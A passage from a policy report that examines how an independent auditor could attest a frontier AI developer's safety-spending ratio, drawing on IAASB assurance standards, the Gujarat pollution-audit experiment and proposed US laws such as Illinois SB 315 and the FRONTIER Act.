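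IFP is more cautious about slowing AI development. It wants the government to intervene only after automated AI research passes a threshold of serious danger, and then to encourage developers to move resources into safety or into serving customers. It also warns against creating a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused. Its plan would avoid a permanent minimum, but a regulator that rewarded developers for shifting resources to safety would still have to decide what counted as safety.

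The AI Futures Project's two versions would probably work better together than separately. A developer could count published research after a brief check that it concerned AI safety, but unpublished research would count only if auditors classified it as safety under a fixed list. For example, if the minimum is 10 percent of compute, a developer might spend 8 percent on published research and 3 percent on work it cannot publish. If the auditors accepted two thirds of the unpublished work, the developer would just meet the minimum, and the auditors would need to examine only 3 of the 11 percentage points closely. The law would also need to cap how much unpublished research can count, or developers would have a reason to describe ordinary research as too dangerous to release.

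## Who is competent to audit the figure, and to what standard?

Even a law with clear definitions needs someone outside the developer to check the ratio. Accountants call this attestation. The developer calculates the figure, and an independent practitioner formally concludes whether it meets stated criteria. The main international standard for attesting anything other than past financial accounts is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Practitioners can use it for a sustainability report or a company's statement that it has complied with a law, so it would also cover a safety-spending ratio. Practitioners do not have to be accountants, but their firms must follow ethics and quality-control rules at least as demanding as the accounting profession's.

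### What an attestation needs

The practitioner must first decide whether the figure can be audited. The IAASB requires the criteria for measuring it to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. For a safety-spending ratio, complete criteria would cover idle chips and failed runs. Reliable criteria would lead two competent people to similar figures, and neutral criteria would not let a developer pick its allocation method after seeing the results.

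Legislators cannot make up for a vague definition of safety by asking for a less demanding audit, because under IAASB's standard, criteria that are unsuitable for a thorough engagement are also unsuitable for a lighter one. If the criteria are unsuitable and nobody will change them, the practitioner must refuse the work unless a law compels it, and in that case may not say in the report that the work followed the standard. A statute that ordered an audit of "safety spending" without defining the term would therefore produce reports that look like attestations but lack the backing of the standard.

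The standard allows an auditor to attest one part of a subject when only that part has suitable criteria. An auditor could attest a developer's total compute and the chip-hours of named projects, and leave the regulator to make the hardest judgments, about which of those projects count as safety.

The auditor also has to expect to get enough evidence, of good enough quality, to reach a conclusion. If a developer refused access to its project plans and the auditor believed this would make a conclusion impossible, the auditor would normally have to decline the engagement.

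An independent auditor must be able to reach a conclusion without improper influence and must also appear able to do so. The accountants' ethics code that the IAASB relies on covers shareholdings, business relationships, recent employment at the client, long association with it, consulting work and the relative size of fees. Several of these would be common among people who know frontier AI well.

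### Reasonable assurance, limited assurance and agreed-upon procedures

An auditor giving reasonable assurance reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion on whether the figure is free of material misstatement, meaning an error large or serious enough to matter to the report's users. An auditor giving limited assurance accepts a higher risk, does less work, and says only whether anything came to light that suggests such a misstatement. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner carries out specified checks and reports the findings without an overall conclusion.

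| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance | Agreed-upon procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides which checks to do | The practitioner | The practitioner | The parties to the engagement |
| Work on the developer's internal controls | Examines their design and confirms that they exist, and tests them where the conclusion relies on them | Considers how the developer prepared the figure | Only what the parties agreed |
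| Possible result for a claim of $600 million | "The figure is fairly stated" | "Nothing suggests that it is materially wrong" | "Of 50 job tags, 46 matched the project register" |
| International standard | ISAE 3000 | ISAE 3000 | ISRS 4400 |
| American name | Examination | Review | Agreed-upon procedures |

The American names come from the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which generally require independence for all three services. ISRS 4400 does not itself require independence, so a law that used the international standard would have to add the requirement.

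According to the IAASB, limited assurance can range from little more than a clearly inconsequential gain in confidence to just short of reasonable assurance. An auditor giving limited assurance might use quarterly totals instead of monthly ones and do less to test whether the data are reliable, and so could miss a developer that relabels projects in December. The IAASB advises that users need more assurance when a wrong conclusion would have serious consequences for them, which suggests that a ratio carrying penalties needs reasonable assurance.

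Agreed-upon procedures would be useful in a trial year. A regulator could ask every developer's auditor to perform the same checks, comparing a set number of job tags with the project register and matching specified kinds of invoice to specified kinds of cluster. The regulator could then see where the records were weak before it asked anyone for an audit opinion. However, a developer might advertise the findings as a clean audit.

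### How accountants use outside experts

Accountants often attest to figures they could not calculate themselves, such as the value of an oil field. Under IAASB standards, the partner in charge must know enough about the subject to accept responsibility for the conclusion, but can use experts for the rest. The practitioner has to assess an expert's competence and objectivity, understand enough of the expert's field, agree on the scope of the work, and judge whether the work is adequate. A partner who cannot follow an argument about whether a training run was really a deception experiment should not sign an opinion that depends on that argument.

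Objectivity may be harder to find than competence. Many people who can judge frontier research have worked for a frontier developer, own shares in one or hope to join one. A practitioner who uses an external expert must ask about such interests. IAASB (2026) has amended ISAE 3000 and related standards to fit newer ethics rules on external experts. The amendments apply to assurance engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Under the ethics rules, an accountant may not use the work of an expert found to lack competence, capability or objectivity. A shareholding could therefore prevent an audit firm from using its only specialist in a subject.

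Another possible model is certification. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control its use or development of AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against that standard. It builds on general rules about certifiers' impartiality and adds requirements on auditors' knowledge of AI and the time they should spend on an audit. A certifier might check that a developer has a procedure for approving safety projects, but it would not calculate what the projects cost, and a company with excellent procedures could still spend very little on safety.

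A group led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, proposed more specialised standards in January 2026. The group's four AI Assurance Levels range from audits of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels would make it easier to compare how thorough two audits were. But they are meant for claims about safety and security, so a developer could in principle earn a high level without anyone adding up its safety spending.

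None of these standards defines AI safety research, provides a method for dividing a training run between two purposes, or sets a test of competence for people who classify dual-use work. Auditors of greenhouse gas emissions, by contrast, have a dedicated assurance standard, ISAE 3410, and common measurement rules that companies have used for over two decades. An AI regulator would have to write equivalents of both.

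### One engagement, from criteria to signature

The developer claimed $600 million of safety compute out of $5.93 billion of research compute. The claim included a $300 million share of a combined training run, which the developer calculated with the Shapley value. Suppose the law prescribes that method and sets a 10 percent minimum.

| Step | Who leads | What that person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accept the work | Accountant | Checks independence, access and whether the criteria are suitable |
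| 2. Confirm the base | Accountant and cluster engineer | Match invoices to clusters, and clusters to scheduler logs |
| 3. Test the controls | Cluster engineer | Submits a test job with an invalid project tag to see whether the scheduler rejects it |
| 4. Classify projects | Machine-learning researcher | Reads the plans, code and results of the largest projects and a random sample of the others |
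| 5. Check the shared run | Researcher and engineer | Repeat small versions of the run and examine the cost estimates |
| 6. Add up the errors | Accountant | Asks the developer to correct them and decides whether the rest matter |
| 7. Sign the report | Accountant | Takes responsibility for the whole conclusion |

The accountant should also involve the researcher in the first step, because a definition that looks clear to an accountant may mean little to someone who trains models.

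The amount of testing depends on how likely an error is and how likely the developer is to catch it. If I is the chance that the claim would contain a material error without any controls, C the chance that the developer's controls would miss it, and D the chance that the auditor's tests would also miss it, a common textbook model puts the risk of a wrong opinion at

$$R = I\times C\times D$$

If the auditor puts I at 60 percent and C at 50 percent, and wants R to be no more than 5 percent, D can be at most about 17 percent. The earlier random sample of 20 projects out of 100 meets that limit when ten projects have false labels, because it has a 90 percent chance of catching at least one. If only two have false labels, the sample misses both about 64 percent of the time, which is well over the limit. The IAASB names the same three components but treats them as matters of judgment, not precise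 measurement, so the numbers are best used to plan the work.

Suppose the auditors find three errors. A $12 million "safety" project was ordinary product testing, the developer counted a $3 million job twice in its safety total, and it overlooked $4 million of real safety work already in the base. The corrected claim is

$$600-12-3+4=589$$

or $589 million, which is 9.93 percent of the base. If the developer corrects its report, the auditor can give a clean opinion on it, even though the report now shows a breach. If it refuses, the auditor should qualify the opinion or state that the figure is wrong. A clean opinion means that the figure is fairly stated, and it is easy to mistake this for a finding that the developer has complied. The law should require the report to give the attested ratio and the legal minimum next to each other.

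### A margin of $7 million

Ten percent of $5.93 billion is $593 million, so the original claim of $600 million passed by only $7 million. Financial auditors often begin with a tolerance of around 5 percent of some total, such as profit. Five percent of the claim is $30 million, so an auditor using that tolerance could accept the claim when the true figure was $570 million, or 9.6 percent of the base.

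Errors in the base matter too. If the developer has overstated qualifying spending by $e_Q$ and understated the base by $e_B$, it has really missed the minimum when

$$e_Q+m\,e_B > Q-mB$$

The right-hand side is the developer's margin, here $7 million. The developer would be below the minimum if it had overstated its qualifying spending by more than $7 million, or if it had left out more than $70 million (only 1.2 percent) of the base. Smaller errors can have the same effect in combination. If the developer had overstated its qualifying spending by $4 million and left $40 million out of the base, its true ratio would be 9.98 percent.

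The IAASB requires practitioners to consider materiality when they plan the work and when they judge the result. A fixed percentage is only a starting point for deciding what is material. In 1999, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission advised that a small error in financial accounts can be material if it affects whether a company complies with its loan agreements or with regulations. By the same reasoning, any error that changes whether a developer meets the minimum should be material, whatever its size.

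This is easy to write into a law but expensive to apply. The uncertainty in a random sample shrinks roughly with the square root of its size. Reducing it from $30 million to $7 million would take about 18 times as many sampled items, because

$$\left(\frac{30}{7}\right)^2\approx 18.4$$

The auditor could save some effort by checking every large run and only a sample of the small ones, but most of the difficulty in this case is in the combined run. Under the Shapley value, half of any error in the estimated cost of a separate safety run carries into the claim. The developer put that cost at $400 million, so an overestimate of $14 million, or 3.5 percent, would use up the whole margin. No engineer can estimate the cost of a run that never took place to within 3.5 percent with much confidence. An auditor might therefore find the $600 million estimate reasonable and still be unable to say that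 the developer had complied.

A law could deal with this by requiring the claim to meet the minimum after the auditor subtracts a standard allowance for error. With an allowance of 5 percent, the developer would need to claim about $624 million, or 10.5 percent of the base. A 10 percent minimum would therefore require slightly more than 10 percent in practice, but developers with good records could qualify for a smaller allowance.

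### The Gujarat experiment

An auditor with the right skills may still give a client the answer it wants. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) provides the best evidence on how to prevent this, from a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations risked losing business.

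The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers left about half of them under the usual arrangement and changed several things for the rest:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent technicians to measure a random sample of readings again.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

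Under the usual arrangement, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. About 29 percent of their readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new arrangement cut these false readings by about 80 percent, which would leave roughly 6 percent. Plants under the new arrangement also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants.

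Some auditors worked under both arrangements and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that they already knew how to measure pollution. It is harder to tell from the experiment which change mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced most of them together. A legislature that copied only the central fund could not count on the same result.

### How far it transfers to AI

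The re-checks would be the hardest part to copy. A technician can put a second probe in a chimney and compare the two numbers, and a second team could likewise recalculate a developer's chip-hours. But if the two teams disagreed about whether a project was safety research, neither answer would be an objective measurement. Re-checking classifications would still be useful for measuring how consistent auditors are. The regulator could also publish a set of past projects with agreed classifications and test auditors on similar ones.

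Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do the work. In AI there might be six developers and three qualified audit firms. If a regulator assigned firms at random each year, a developer would have a one in three chance of keeping the same auditor. Strict rotation would prevent that, but every firm would return to each developer within three years, so it would have reason to avoid offending any developer.

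*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes similar protections for audits of AI safety practices. Developers would pay auditors through a fund run by the regulator, auditors would rotate, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. The plan would also limit staff moves between auditors and the developers they examine. In its final phase, each developer would choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign another. Any marked difference between their reports would trigger a review. This comparison resembles Gujarat's re-checks but would not need a third team every time.

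A revenue cap is difficult to meet in a market this small. Under a cap of 20 percent per client, a specialist firm with no other income needs at least five clients. With six developers and one auditor for each, only one such firm could comply. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market. The large accounting firms would meet almost any cap because most of their income comes from elsewhere, but some also buy AI models from these developers or sell consulting services built on those models.

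ARI concludes that no healthy market for independent AI verifiers exists yet, and wants government examiners to conduct all the examinations at first. Private firms would join only after an official had certified, separately for each type of risk, that accredited firms had enough capacity. The government would always keep a share of the examinations to check the private firms' work and maintain its own expertise. This approach seems right for a safety-spending ratio too. A public team of perhaps a few dozen accountants, engineers and researchers could examine every frontier developer, and would not depend on those developers for future business. The government would have to pay enough to recruit them, and would need rules to stop them from leaving for the companies they had just examined.

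### What Illinois requires

Illinois is the first US state to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from reliance on developers' own documents to independent verification.

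DLA Piper (2026) explains that the audit covers compliance with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks. These frameworks are a developer's published procedures for managing catastrophic risks. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. It does not require the auditor to examine how much the developer spends on safety.

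Its rules on auditors would still be a useful starting point for a spending law. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The lead auditor signs the report, which must list the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

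The same text lets developers restrict note-taking and copying to protect trade secrets. An auditor needs working papers to show how it reached its conclusion, and a regulator needs them to re-check the work. A spending law could let the auditor keep full notes in a secure room at the developer's offices, where the regulator could read them.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the Illinois provisions well designed but expects trouble because each developer chooses and pays its auditor. He predicts a race to the bottom in which auditors compete to cause their clients the least difficulty. The law tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and gives no state agency explicit power to write more detailed rules. In the United States, that phrase usually refers to audits of financial statements, so two auditors could apply very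 different methods to a safety framework and both claim to have complied. The evidence from Gujarat makes his prediction plausible, although nobody has yet carried out an Illinois audit.

### Bills that would license or register auditors

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit. The largest, roughly five companies, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has championed this model, says the bill holds developers and verifiers to the same standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. Verifiers would compete and choose their own methods, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable.

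Competition may improve the methods, but it could also reproduce the problem in Gujarat if developers choose the verifier. Bullock thought that an earlier draft of the bill could avoid this because it required a federal agency to write rules on licensing, conflicts of interest and minimum standards for audits. He also noticed that the draft left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's safety measures inadequate. A ratio has an advantage here because a law can attach a consequence directly to a shortfall.

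Anthropic's draft federal bill would require outside evaluators to register with the Department of Commerce, review developers and their models regularly, and report certain imminent dangers to the department within 72 hours. Baker Botts describes the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

In 2025, the California bill SB 813 originally proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI models and that certified developers receive some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405, another California bill that year, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that the public be able to report their misconduct. Neither bill set a minimum level of safety spending.

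| Measure | Status | Who would check | What they would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from January 2028 | An auditor the developer hires | Compliance with the rules on safety frameworks |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Independent auditors, and licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Mitigation of catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft in November 2026 | Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce | Developers and their models |
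| ARI's blueprint | Published proposal | Government examiners, later with accredited firms | Whether safety frameworks are adequate and developers follow them |

None of these measures sets a minimum for safety spending or requires an auditor to attest a safety share. Becker's planned bill would, but its verification rules are not public. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to defining a base. It uses AI development spending over three years to help decide which developers face heavier duties, and counts that spending regardless of how the company accounts for it. ARI would require confidential quarterly reports on automated AI research, including the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each of four categories. One category covers safety, evaluation and oversight, and developers would have to publish a summary for it. This would give an auditor part of the numerator but would miss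 safety research that people still direct closely.

The FRONTIER Act could also affect a state spending law, because it would override state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, including those in Illinois. A minimum ratio is not one of these rules, so California might keep the ratio but lose the independent audit that makes it credible. The bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.
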